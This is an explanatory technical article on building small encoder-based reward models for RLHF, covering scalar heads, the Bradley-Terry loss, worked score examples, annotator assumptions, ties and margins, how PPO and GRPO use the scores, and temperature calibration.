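# Small-encoder reward models for RLHF: scalar heads, Bradley-Terry training and Siamese encoding compared

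## From a text encoder to a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and predicts how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers collect human judgements of answers and train a model to predict those judgements.

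Most reward models are large language models with billions of parameters and a new output layer. Much smaller ones start from text encoders such as BERT or DeBERTa, which have roughly 66 million to 435 million parameters and turn text into vectors instead of continuing it.

### RLHF in one pass

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024). Developers sample responses to a prompt, most often two. People pick the one they prefer, or mark on a graded scale how strongly they prefer it. Each judgement becomes a preference pair, which is a prompt with one response labelled chosen and another labelled rejected. The developers fit a reward model to these pairs so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. They then run a reinforcement learning algorithm, which samples new responses from the language model, scores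 them with the reward model and updates the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

People judge responses only when the preference data is collected. During optimisation, the reward model scores responses in their place, so its systematic errors carry over into the language model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers have to learn the reward model from data. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs, a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

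A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N, a developer samples N responses to one prompt and keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest, leaving the language model unchanged. In data filtering, the developer scores a large pool of responses and discards the low scorers before training on the rest. Best-of-N needs only the right order among responses to the same prompt. A filter with one fixed cut-off needs scores that are comparable across prompts, and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the size of the gaps between scores as well as to their order.

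### The scalar head

Encoders and decoders are both transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. In each layer, it updates these vectors with information from other tokens, a process called attention. Most large language models are decoders, which suit writing from left to right because each token attends only to earlier ones. In an encoder, every token attends to every other.

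Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set the pattern that encoder reward models still follow. They put a special classification token, CLS for short, at the front of every input, and a separator token between two texts that belong together. For a reward model the two texts are the prompt and the response, so the input runs: CLS, prompt, separator, response. The encoder produces one vector per token. The developer pools these into a single summary vector h, and a scalar head, which is just a linear layer, maps h to one number:

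r(x, y) = w·h + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a learned constant. Suppose h had only three entries, (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), with w = (0.4, 0.3, 0.6) and b = −0.1. The score would be 0.2 − 0.3 + 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.0. In practice, h has 768 entries in the base size of BERT and 1,024 in the large size. The head of a large model therefore has 1,025 parameters, while the encoder has hundreds of millions. Most of what the model learns about preferences has to go into the encoder, so Devlin and colleagues fine-tune all of its parameters along with the new layer.

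The vector h is commonly either the final vector at the CLS token or the average of the final vectors of all n tokens, h = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n. Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until fine-tuning, because pretraining uses it only to predict whether one passage follows another. RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ModernBERT dropped that task, so fine-tuning presumably has to teach those models from scratch to summarise the text at the CLS position. Roitman (2026), in the self-published *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, reports an experiment by Behrendt and colleagues in which pooling over all tokens and layers, using maxima rather than averages, beat the plain CLS vector. The task was text classification and the gains were clearest where training data was scarce, so the result is weak evidence about a reward model with tens of thousands of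 preference pairs.

With a decoder, the formula is the same, but h has to come from the last token, since only that token has attended to the whole prompt and response. Lambert's sample code first finds where each text ends, because texts in a batch differ in length and the shorter ones are filled out with padding tokens. An encoder doesn't need this step because its CLS token always comes first.

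A less trivial difference is that an encoder lets the prompt's tokens attend to the response, while a decoder processes the prompt without access to the response. There is some evidence that attending in both directions may help. Devlin and colleagues compared BERT-base with OpenAI's first GPT, a decoder of the same size and nearly the same architecture apart from the direction of attention. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, BERT-base averaged 79.6 and GPT averaged 75.1. But the two models also had different pretraining objectives, and we can infer little about a decoder a hundred times larger from a result at 110 million parameters.

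### The encoder families

Five encoder families recur in work on small reward models. The parameter counts below include the embedding table, which holds a starting vector for each vocabulary token.

| Encoder | Parameters | Longest input |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 66M | 512 tokens |
| BERT | 110M (base), 340M (large) | 512 tokens |
| RoBERTa | 125M (base), 355M (large) | 512 tokens |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 184M (base), about 435M (large) | 512 tokens |
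| ModernBERT | 149M (base), 395M (large) | 8,192 tokens |

BERT learned to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens in each text from the words on both sides. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, then trained a network with half as many layers to imitate BERT. It is 40% smaller and 60% faster, and by their measure it retains 97% of BERT's language understanding. They also removed the embeddings that mark which of two texts a token belongs to (*Analyzing the Generalizability of Deep Contextualized Language Representations For Text Classification*, 2023), so in a DistilBERT reward model only the separator token marks where the prompt ends.

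RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but improves its training. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) carefully repeated BERT's pretraining and concluded that the original was badly undertrained. They used more data and larger batches, and hid different tokens on each pass over a text.

DeBERTa changes the attention mechanism by keeping separate vectors for each token's content and position. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) also replaces the fill-in-the-blank training task. A small generator network swaps some tokens for plausible alternatives, and the main network predicts whether each token is the original. Every position therefore gives a training signal, not only the 15% hidden in the fill-in-the-blank task. On GLUE, the large DeBERTaV3 model averaged 91.4, against 88.8 for RoBERTa-large and 84.1 for BERT-large.

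ModernBERT is the newest of the five. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues trained it on 2 trillion tokens, including program code, and raised the input limit to 8,192 tokens (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024). To reduce the computation needed for long inputs, they let each token attend to all the others only in every third layer. In the remaining layers, each token attends only within a 128-token window.

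The input limit matters for reward models because the prompt and the response must share it. In English, 512 tokens is a little under 400 words. Longer inputs are usually truncated, so the model may score a response without its ending.

The size of DeBERTa-v3-large needs a note, since papers give two figures for the same model. Microsoft's *deberta v3 large* page lists 304 million parameters in the backbone, meaning the layers that do the processing, and another 131 million in the embeddings. The sum is 435 million; Keras' *DebertaV3Backbone model* page counts 434.01 million. The embeddings are so large because the vocabulary has 128,000 entries, each with a vector of 1,024 numbers, where BERT's has 30,000 entries. In the base model they actually outweigh the rest, at about 98 million against 86 million. Embeddings take up memory but add little computation, because the model only looks them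 up, so 304 million is the better guide to speed and 435 million to storage. (The 350 million that Roitman gives for the large model matches neither count.)

The best encoder depends on the task. Warner and colleagues found that DeBERTa-v3-large scored slightly higher than ModernBERT-large on GLUE, 91.4 to 90.4. In their search tests, where the encoder compresses the query and the document separately into one vector each, DeBERTa-v3-large scored 25.6, behind both ModernBERT-large (44.0) and BERT-large (38.9). A scalar head on a prompt and response read together is closer to the GLUE tasks, several of which concern pairs of sentences. A design that encodes texts separately and compares their vectors is closer to search, so DeBERTa's lead might well disappear there. These results are a reason to test more than one encoder, but they don't rank encoders as reward models, because neither benchmark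 measures preferences.

### Three questions about one model

"Scalar", "Bradley-Terry" and "Siamese" describe different aspects of a reward model, so one model can be all three. "Scalar" describes the model's output, "Bradley-Terry" describes its loss (the quantity that training tries to make small), and "Siamese" describes which texts it encodes together.

| Model | Output | Loss | Texts read together |
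|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa scalar model | One score per response | Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs | Prompt and one response |
| Rating regressor | One score per response | Squared error against a human or AI rating | Prompt and one response |
| Siamese classifier | Which of two responses is better | Usually cross-entropy on the preference label | One response at a time, with or without the prompt |
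| Joint pair encoder | Which of two responses is better | Usually cross-entropy on the preference label | Prompt and both responses |

The Bradley-Terry loss subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and takes the negative log of the sigmoid of the difference, so it falls as the difference grows. Rating regression trains the same head to predict an absolute rating. A developer can move from the table's first row to its second without changing the architecture.

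Siamese encoding means running one encoder, with the same weights, on each response separately. The DeBERTa scalar model in the first row does this during training. Lambert's code for the loss calls a single model once on the chosen text and once on the rejected text, then subtracts the scores. This model therefore combines a scalar head, Bradley-Terry training and Siamese encoding. The Siamese classifier differs in that it feeds two vectors into a classifier instead of subtracting two scores.

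Search engineers use different terms for this, which adds to the confusion. Roitman explains that a bi-encoder processes a query and a document separately, while a cross-encoder processes them as one input. His formula for a cross-encoder's relevance score is the same as the scalar reward model's, with the query in place of the prompt. A scalar reward model is therefore a cross-encoder with respect to the prompt and the response, and Siamese with respect to the two responses. The term "joint" is ambiguous unless it is clear which texts the model encodes together.

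Only the joint pair encoder lets the tokens of one response attend to those of the other. That could help when two answers differ by a single digit or line of code. However, it gives no standalone score for a response, and the number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of candidates.

### Pairwise accuracy and the first RewardBench

Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, which is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%. For a scalar model, only the sign of the score difference matters, so a margin of 0.01 counts the same as a margin of 5, and adding 10 to every score doesn't change the accuracy. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. It also doesn't compare responses to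 different prompts.

Reward models reach a maximum accuracy of between 60% and 70% on older test sets because the people who labelled them often disagreed, according to Lambert and colleagues. They built RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, from pairs of responses with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The reward model scores the two responses independently, and the item counts as a win if the chosen one scores higher.

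There are 2,985 such items in four categories. Chat has 358, most of them easy, such as a GPT-4 Turbo response paired with one from the far weaker Alpaca 7B. Chat-Hard has 456, many of them adversarial, with a rejected response that reads well but answers a slightly different question. Safety has 740, which test whether a model prefers refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless requests that contain alarming words. Without the harmless requests, a model that always preferred refusals would score very well. Reasoning has 1,431, of which 984 pair correct code with buggy code and 447 pair correct mathematics with faulty solutions. The two responses in a code item may differ by only one or two tokens.

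The categories measure different things. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model with 34 billion parameters, ranked 96.9% of the Chat items correctly but only 57.2% of Chat-Hard. On one adversarial subset of Chat-Hard it scored 31.3%, far below chance, so it systematically favored the wrong answer. Small gaps in Chat-Hard scores deserve little weight because, with 456 items, sampling error alone is about 4.5 percentage points either way for a score near 57%.

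Within each category, Lambert and colleagues average over items, except in Reasoning, where they give code and mathematics equal weight. The overall score in their paper also includes a fifth part, Prior Sets, which consists of older preference test sets and has half the weight of the others. Including it can change the order of models. Tülu 2 70B, a DPO model, averages 79.0 over the four main categories, ahead of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model at 77.3. With Prior Sets included, it drops to 76.1, below the Mistral model's 76.9. Two RewardBench totals are comparable only if both include Prior Sets or both leave it out.

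## A DistilBERT reward model and what the Bradley-Terry loss makes of its scores

DistilBERT, the smallest of the five encoders, is enough to show how Bradley-Terry training works. One public example, narinzar's *reward-model-from-scratch* on Hugging Face, uses DistilBERT with average pooling and a scalar head. narinzar generated 1,447 preference pairs and labelled them by a fixed rule that prefers the longer and more polite response. Training used 1,158 of the pairs in batches of 16, with three passes through the data, or about 220 updates. The source is an unreviewed model card by one person, which illustrates the recipe but is not evidence that the recipe works on real preferences.

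### One training step

For a single preference pair, an update runs as follows.

1. The training program builds two inputs. One holds the prompt and the chosen response, the other holds the same prompt and the rejected response. It splits both into tokens, cuts off whatever exceeds the 512-token limit, and pads the shorter texts in the batch.
2. It runs DistilBERT on each input, with the same weights both times.
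3. It pools the vectors of the real tokens, leaving out the padding, into a summary vector h_c for the chosen response and h_r for the rejected one. The scalar head turns them into two scores, r_c and r_r.
4. It subtracts the scores to get the score difference, Δ = r_c − r_r, and computes the loss, −log σ(Δ), where σ is the sigmoid function.
5. It works out how the loss would change with each parameter, averages this over the batch, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Both runs of the encoder contribute to the change in the one set of weights.

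If the prompt is very long, or the responses differ only near the end, truncation can make the two inputs in a pair identical. They then get the same score, and the model learns nothing from the pair. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, another individual's unreviewed model card, reports removing only one such pair out of 62,688. Far more pairs lose some text without becoming identical.

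### From win probabilities to the loss

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item i has a positive strength p_i, and it beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item with twice its opponent's strength wins two times out of three. A linear layer can output negative numbers, so reward modellers write the strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i):

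P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_i) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, so equal scores mean an even chance.

Lambert derives the loss by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(Δ) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. The loss for one pair is therefore

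L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

Papers use both forms, which can look like two different losses. The derivative with respect to the score difference is short:

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − 1

The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to Δ, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is always negative, so a larger Δ always means a smaller loss. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same loss for image generators, sums up the resulting update as "winner up, loser down". The size of the derivative, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the model gave to the rejected response. It is 0.047 at Δ = 3, 0.5 at Δ = 0 and 0.953 at Δ = −3. Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore produce the largest updates, and pairs it already gets right by a wide margin produce almost none. This makes training vulnerable to mislabelled pairs, because a good model disagrees with their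 labels and so gets large updates from them.

It is also worth following the derivative back into the scalar head. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one pair changes the head's weights by

η · (1 − σ(Δ)) · (h_c − h_r)

Anything the two summary vectors have in common cancels when the scores are subtracted. If one entry of the vector recorded only the topic of the prompt, it would be the same for both responses, and the loss would not change its weight. The head's constant b also cancels. It shifts both scores equally, so its gradient is zero and the loss never changes it. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) leaves the constant out of its reward models.

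### Three scores worked through

Suppose a trained model gives three responses to one prompt the scores A = 2.0, B = 1.2 and C = −0.5. The differences are 0.8 for A over B, 1.7 for B over C and 2.5 for A over C. Applying the sigmoid to these differences gives the probabilities in the first column of numbers below.

| Quantity | Original scores | 5 added to each | Each doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B, C | 2.0, 1.2, −0.5 | 7.0, 6.2, 4.5 | 4.0, 2.4, −1.0 |
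| P(A beats B) | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.832 |
| P(B beats C) | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.968 |
| P(A beats C) | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.993 |
| Loss if the annotator chose A over B | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.184 |
| Loss if the annotator chose B over A | 1.171 | 1.171 | 1.784 |

If the annotator preferred A to B, the loss on that pair is −log 0.690 = 0.371, and its derivative with respect to A's score minus B's is −0.310. If the annotator preferred B, the loss is −log 0.310 = 1.171, and its derivative with respect to B's score minus A's is −0.690. The gradient on the weights is therefore more than twice as large in the second case.

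Adding 5 to every score leaves the ranking, the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. Doubling every score keeps the ranking and the pairwise accuracy but makes the probabilities more extreme. Whether that lowers the loss depends on how often annotators agree. Suppose the original scores predict that 69% of annotators will choose A over B. If all of them choose A, doubling the scores halves the loss. If 69% do, doubling raises the average loss from 0.619 to 0.680, so training would shrink the scores again. Pairwise accuracy is the same for both sets of scores, which is one reason to look at the loss on held-out pairs as well.

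### The annotators behind the formula

The formula came from ranking competitors, and it isn't obvious why it should describe people reading chatbot answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out a group of assumptions that would justify it:

- Every response y to a prompt x has a fixed true utility, u(x, y).
- Each annotator judges that utility with a personal bias, which may differ from response to response, and picks the response for which utility plus bias is higher.
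- The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt and the responses. This is the case if the biases are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right.

An annotator's choice is deterministic in this account. Labels look random only because we don't know which annotator will get the pair.

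The sigmoid follows from the Gumbel biases. Let D be the utility of response 1 minus that of response 2, and let t be the annotator's bias on response 1. Response 1 wins if the bias on response 2 is below t + D, which has probability exp(−e^−(t+D)) for a standard Gumbel variable. Averaging over t, whose density is e^−t · exp(−e^−t), and substituting v = e^−t gives the integral of exp(−v(1 + e^−D)) over all positive v. This integral equals 1 / (1 + e^−D), or σ(D).

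It is at least as natural to assume a Gaussian bias. If the difference between the biases follows a standard normal distribution, the probability becomes Φ(D), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's 1927 model, which in practice is hard to tell apart from Bradley-Terry. If we divide the differences in the worked example by 1.7 to put both curves on about the same scale, Thurstone's model gives 0.681, 0.841 and 0.929, where Bradley-Terry gives 0.690, 0.846 and 0.924. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to a better empirical fit and easier mathematics.

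The curves diverge far from zero, which affects how much damage a wrong label can do. When a label contradicts a score difference of 8, the Bradley-Terry loss is about 8.0, while the rescaled Gaussian loss is about 13.6. The Bradley-Terry loss grows in proportion to the size of the contradiction, and the Gaussian loss grows roughly with its square. This makes the Bradley-Terry loss safer for labels as noisy as most preference data.

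The third assumption seems the hardest to believe. It requires annotators to disagree as much about an arithmetic problem as about a poem, and it rules out groups of annotators with lasting differences in taste. If a third of annotators always want short answers, their biases on two short answers are far from independent.

Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots, also uses the Bradley-Terry model, and its 130 chatbots had taken part in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. In a typical preference dataset, each response takes part in only one, which Sun and colleagues point out is too few to estimate a separate strength for every response. A reward model avoids this problem by computing the score from the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar ones. Statisticians have done the same with features of the competitors since the 1970s.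 If we freeze the encoder and train only the scalar head, the procedure is an ordinary logistic regression on h_c − h_r without an intercept. Sun and colleagues also prove that, for a small network trained on fixed embeddings, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks towards zero as pairs accumulate, provided the true utility is a smooth function of the embedding. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuning the encoder, which is what developers usually do.

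### One free constant for each prompt

The worked example added the same constant to every score, but the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt to the reward gives r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so c(x) cancels in the subtraction and the loss on every pair is unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) treats two reward functions that differ in this way as equivalent, since no amount of same-prompt preference data can distinguish them.

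So we can't use a score of 1.5 on one prompt and 0.7 on another to tell which response is better. Zero has no meaning either. EvalForge gives the example of a question about what causes the seasons. The correct answer, about the tilt of the Earth's axis, scored −1.09, and a wrong one, about the Earth moving closer to the Sun, scored −2.31. Both scores are negative, and only the gap of 1.22 between them reflects the model's judgement.

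A trained network's scores still include some constant for each prompt, and there is evidence that this constant isn't arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a public dataset with four human-rated responses per prompt. They scored the responses with six reward models and kept the best-scoring 30% of the whole pool. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, the selected responses averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the model, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, written by two small language models. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Removing the constants should have helped the selection or made no difference if they were noise.

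Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as most of the models trained on ratings. This is probably because one network scores every prompt. A feature that separates good answers from bad ones on one prompt, such as addressing the question, also raises the scores of good answers to other prompts.

However, in the same experiments, average human ratings in a second dataset, HelpSteer2, hardly varied from prompt to prompt beyond what chance would produce, yet between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores lay between prompts. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of them on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that may reflect better responses in the second dataset, but a developer who had planned to keep 30% would still get the wrong amount of data. All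 six models also have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the loss does not guarantee that the constants of a 66-million-parameter DistilBERT are equally informative. A developer who wants to use one to filter across prompts should first check its scores against human ratings. Training on absolute ratings removes the freedom to shift scores by a constant, because such a shift then raises the loss.

### Noise in the scale

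The labels constrain the size of score differences, but that size reflects a mixture of quality and agreement. If 90% of annotators prefer one response, the loss is lowest at a score difference of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If 70% prefer it, the best difference is 0.85. If everyone prefers it, no finite difference minimizes the loss, and the gap keeps growing as training continues. narinzar's data are of this last kind because a consistent rule produced the labels.

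In the Gumbel account, if the biases have scale s, where a larger s means more disagreement, the probability is σ(D/s), and the labels determine only the ratio D/s. A score difference of 0.85 could come from a small gap in quality that annotators judged carefully or from a large gap that they judged in a hurry. The usual practice is to set s to 1, so the difference in learned scores estimates D/s. One can instead fix the scale of the reward and estimate the noise. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does this for a reward that is a weighted mix of several qualities. It requires the weights to sum to one and uses a separate temperature to express how strongly reward differences affect choices.

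Neither option helps if the noise varies by prompt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the situation to using a single rating system for chess, Go and poker. Luck matters much more in poker, so a strong player wins less reliably and ends up with a smaller rating advantage. Preference datasets mix arithmetic, where annotators can check the answer, with poetry, where they can't. A Bradley-Terry model trained on both tends to spread out its scores on arithmetic and compress them on poetry, even if the gap in quality between the best and worst answers is the same for both.

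### Cycles, ties and strength of preference

If A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C. The Bradley-Terry model also requires the probabilities of A beating B and B beating C to determine the probability of A beating C. In the worked example, the odds of A beating B are e^0.8, or 2.23 to 1, and the odds of B beating C are e^1.7, or 5.47 to 1. The odds of A beating C must be their product, 12.2 to 1, which gives the probability of 0.924 in the table. If annotators matched the first two probabilities but chose A over C only 80% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three frequencies.

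*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity among the limitations of the Bradley-Terry loss on the grounds that people's preferences aren't transitive. But annotators don't have to be inconsistent for cycles to appear. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each of them is perfectly consistent. Yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. The scores that fit these labels best are three equal ones, which predict 50% for every pair and hide a two-to-one majority in each. Some pairwise classifiers can represent such cycles, since they don't reduce a response to a single number. How often cycles occur in real preference data is an empirical matter, and a dataset with one comparison per response can't answer it. (The same list includes a bias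 towards long responses. That one comes from the annotators and not from the formula, so a model trained on ratings would pick it up as well.)

A more common problem is that the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for ties. Its two probabilities sum to one, which leaves none for "equally good", and developers usually drop tied pairs before training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed all 1,911 ties they found among the 8,677 pairs in HelpSteer2's published preferences. That discarded 22% of the pairs, the ones that would teach a model when two responses deserve the same score. A developer can instead count a tie as half a win for each response, so that the loss on that pair is lowest when the scores are equal.

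The common practice of reducing graded judgements to chosen and rejected, which Lambert describes, also discards how much better the annotator thought a response was. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs. The chosen response had a higher helpfulness rating than the rejected one in 5,494 of them, the same rating in 1,052 and a lower one in 121. The loss has the same form for all these pairs. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the standard loss for treating pairs uniformly. A pair's weight does vary during training, but with the model's current score difference rather than the strength of the annotator's preference.

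If many people judged each pair, strength would show up in the frequencies, as in the 90% and 70% examples above. With one judgement per pair it can only come through indirectly, from similar pairs. The developers of Meta's Llama 2 chat models therefore put it into the loss, by subtracting a margin m from the score difference:

L = −log σ(Δ − m)

For a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2, the margin m could be 3. In the worked example, where Δ for A over B is 0.8, this margin raises the loss from 0.371 to 2.305 and changes the derivative from −0.310 to −0.900. The gradient now keeps pushing the scores apart until they differ by well over 3. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team removed the margin because its benefit diminished as they scaled up. That is weak evidence about whether it would help an encoder of DistilBERT's size.

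### What best-of-N, PPO and GRPO do with the scores

How much any of this matters depends on the method that uses the scores. The table applies three methods to the same three responses.

| Method | Original scores | 5 added to each | Each doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3: selected response | A | A | A |
| PPO: advantages of A, B, C with a value estimate of 0.9 | 1.1, 0.3, −1.4 | 6.1, 5.3, 3.6 | 3.1, 1.5, −1.9 |
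| GRPO: advantages of A, B, C | 1.06, 0.29, −1.34 | 1.06, 0.29, −1.34 | 1.06, 0.29, −1.34 |

Best-of-N uses only the order of scores within a prompt, so shifting them, stretching them or transforming them in any other way that preserves the order doesn't affect it. When two responses are nearly tied, it may pick one because of a meaningless gap in score, but this does little harm because the other was about as good. When annotators' preferences are cyclic, it still returns a winner, though the scores don't show that the choice was arbitrary.

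PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, was for years the standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. It maximises the reward less a penalty for drifting away from the initial language model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact optimum:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

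Here π₀ is the initial language model, π is the optimal one, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding a free constant c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the optimal model doesn't change.

These constants can still affect PPO during training. PPO uses the advantage, which is the reward minus an estimate of the average reward for that prompt. A second network, the value function, learns this estimate during training. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove that two equivalent reward functions can lead PPO to different updates on the same batch, even if the value function starts out the same. The three scores in the table average 0.9. With that as the value estimate, A and B have positive advantages and C has a negative one, so PPO makes C less likely. If 5 is added to each score while the estimate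 is still 0.9, all three advantages are positive, and the first updates raise the probability of even the worst response. Once the value function has learned the extra 5, the advantages return to 1.1, 0.3 and −1.4. A constant shared by all prompts is easy to learn, and developers often remove it in advance by normalising the rewards. Constants that vary by prompt are harder to learn because the value function has to predict each one from the prompt.

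Wu and colleagues' P3O algorithm uses the reward difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. In their tests on a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. This is at most weak evidence that cancelling the constant helps, since P3O also has no value function and updates on whole responses rather than single tokens, and either difference could also account for the gain.

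The scale of the scores also affects the optimum of PPO training, since doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. With β = 0.5 and a score gap of 0.8, the optimal model multiplies its initial odds of writing A rather than B by exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.95. With doubled scores, the factor is 24.5. A developer who replaces one reward model with another and keeps the old β may therefore unintentionally make the push toward higher-scoring responses much stronger or weaker. The noise problem described earlier also affects PPO, because prompts on which annotators agreed have larger score gaps, so PPO moves the model further from its initial behavior on those prompts.

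Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For the three responses, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 1.04, which gives the advantages in the table. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes only the average, and doubling the scores doubles both the differences from the average and the standard deviation. The advantages therefore do not depend on the constant or the scale, which the labels do not determine. In variants that skip the division, the advantages depend on the scale but not on the constant.

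The division can turn small scoring errors into large advantages. If three responses of practically equal quality score 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99, their GRPO advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. These are about as large as for the original trio, although the score differences are a hundred times smaller and may be pure error. A reward model trained without ties has had little training in giving equal responses equal scores, so it may produce such gaps. In PPO, a gap of 0.01 would have almost no effect. For a developer using GRPO, the lost ties are probably a greater concern than the free constants.

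### Calibrating the probabilities with a temperature

A Bradley-Terry model assigns a probability to every pair, so a developer can test its calibration on held-out pairs. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a developer sorts the pairs into bins by predicted probability, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of pairs in its bin.

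Training often leaves the scores too spread out, since the model can lower its loss on training pairs by widening the gaps between their scores. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number T. The developer freezes the model, computes the score difference Δ for each held-out pair, and searches for the T that minimises the average of −log σ(Δ/T). A T above 1 moves the probabilities towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. Dividing by T doesn't change which response scores higher, so pairwise accuracy stays the same.

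EvalForge's developer followed this recipe with DeBERTa-v3-base, training it at a learning rate of 0.00002 for one pass over 60,700 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset judged by an AI model. The temperature fitted on 1,987 held-out pairs was 1.167, so the raw score differences were about 17% too large. For the question about the seasons, the gap of 1.22 gives a probability of 0.77 without the temperature and 0.74 with it. In the three-response example, a T of 1.167 would lower the probabilities from 0.690 to 0.665 and from 0.924 to 0.895. EvalForge reports no ECE before or after the correction, so we don't know how well calibrated the final model is.

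A temperature applies only to the exact set-up in which the developer fitted it. EvalForge's developer fitted its temperature on inputs of up to 512 tokens, but the serving software allowed up to 1,024. Refitting at the longer limit gave a temperature of 1.140. The discrepancy was small and went unnoticed until an audit. The developer now stores the token limit alongside the temperature in the model's configuration file.

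The same card records a second run, at a learning rate of 0.00005, that ended with a pairwise accuracy of 51%, against 70% for the run that worked. This failure is easy to run into. No temperature can fix it, because the scores contain almost no information about which response is preferred. One run at each setting doesn't establish the limit on the learning rate, but the training loss can reveal the problem early. A model that gives every response the same score has a loss of log 2, or 0.693, on every pair, so a training loss that stays near 0.693 after the first few hundred updates is a sign that the model has learned nothing.

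narinzar's DistilBERT model shows the opposite difficulty. It ranked all 289 held-out pairs correctly, with an ECE of 0.0078. Taken alone, the second figure looks like excellent calibration. But when every answer is right, the ECE is simply the average shortfall of the model's confidence from 100%, so the model was about 99.2% confident on average. That is appropriate for labels that follow a rule without exception. It tells us nothing about pairs on which people disagree, and narinzar expects lower accuracy and a larger calibration gap on a real dataset. Temperature scaling would break down on these pairs, incidentally. When every score difference is positive, a smaller T always lowers the loss, and the search runs towards zero.

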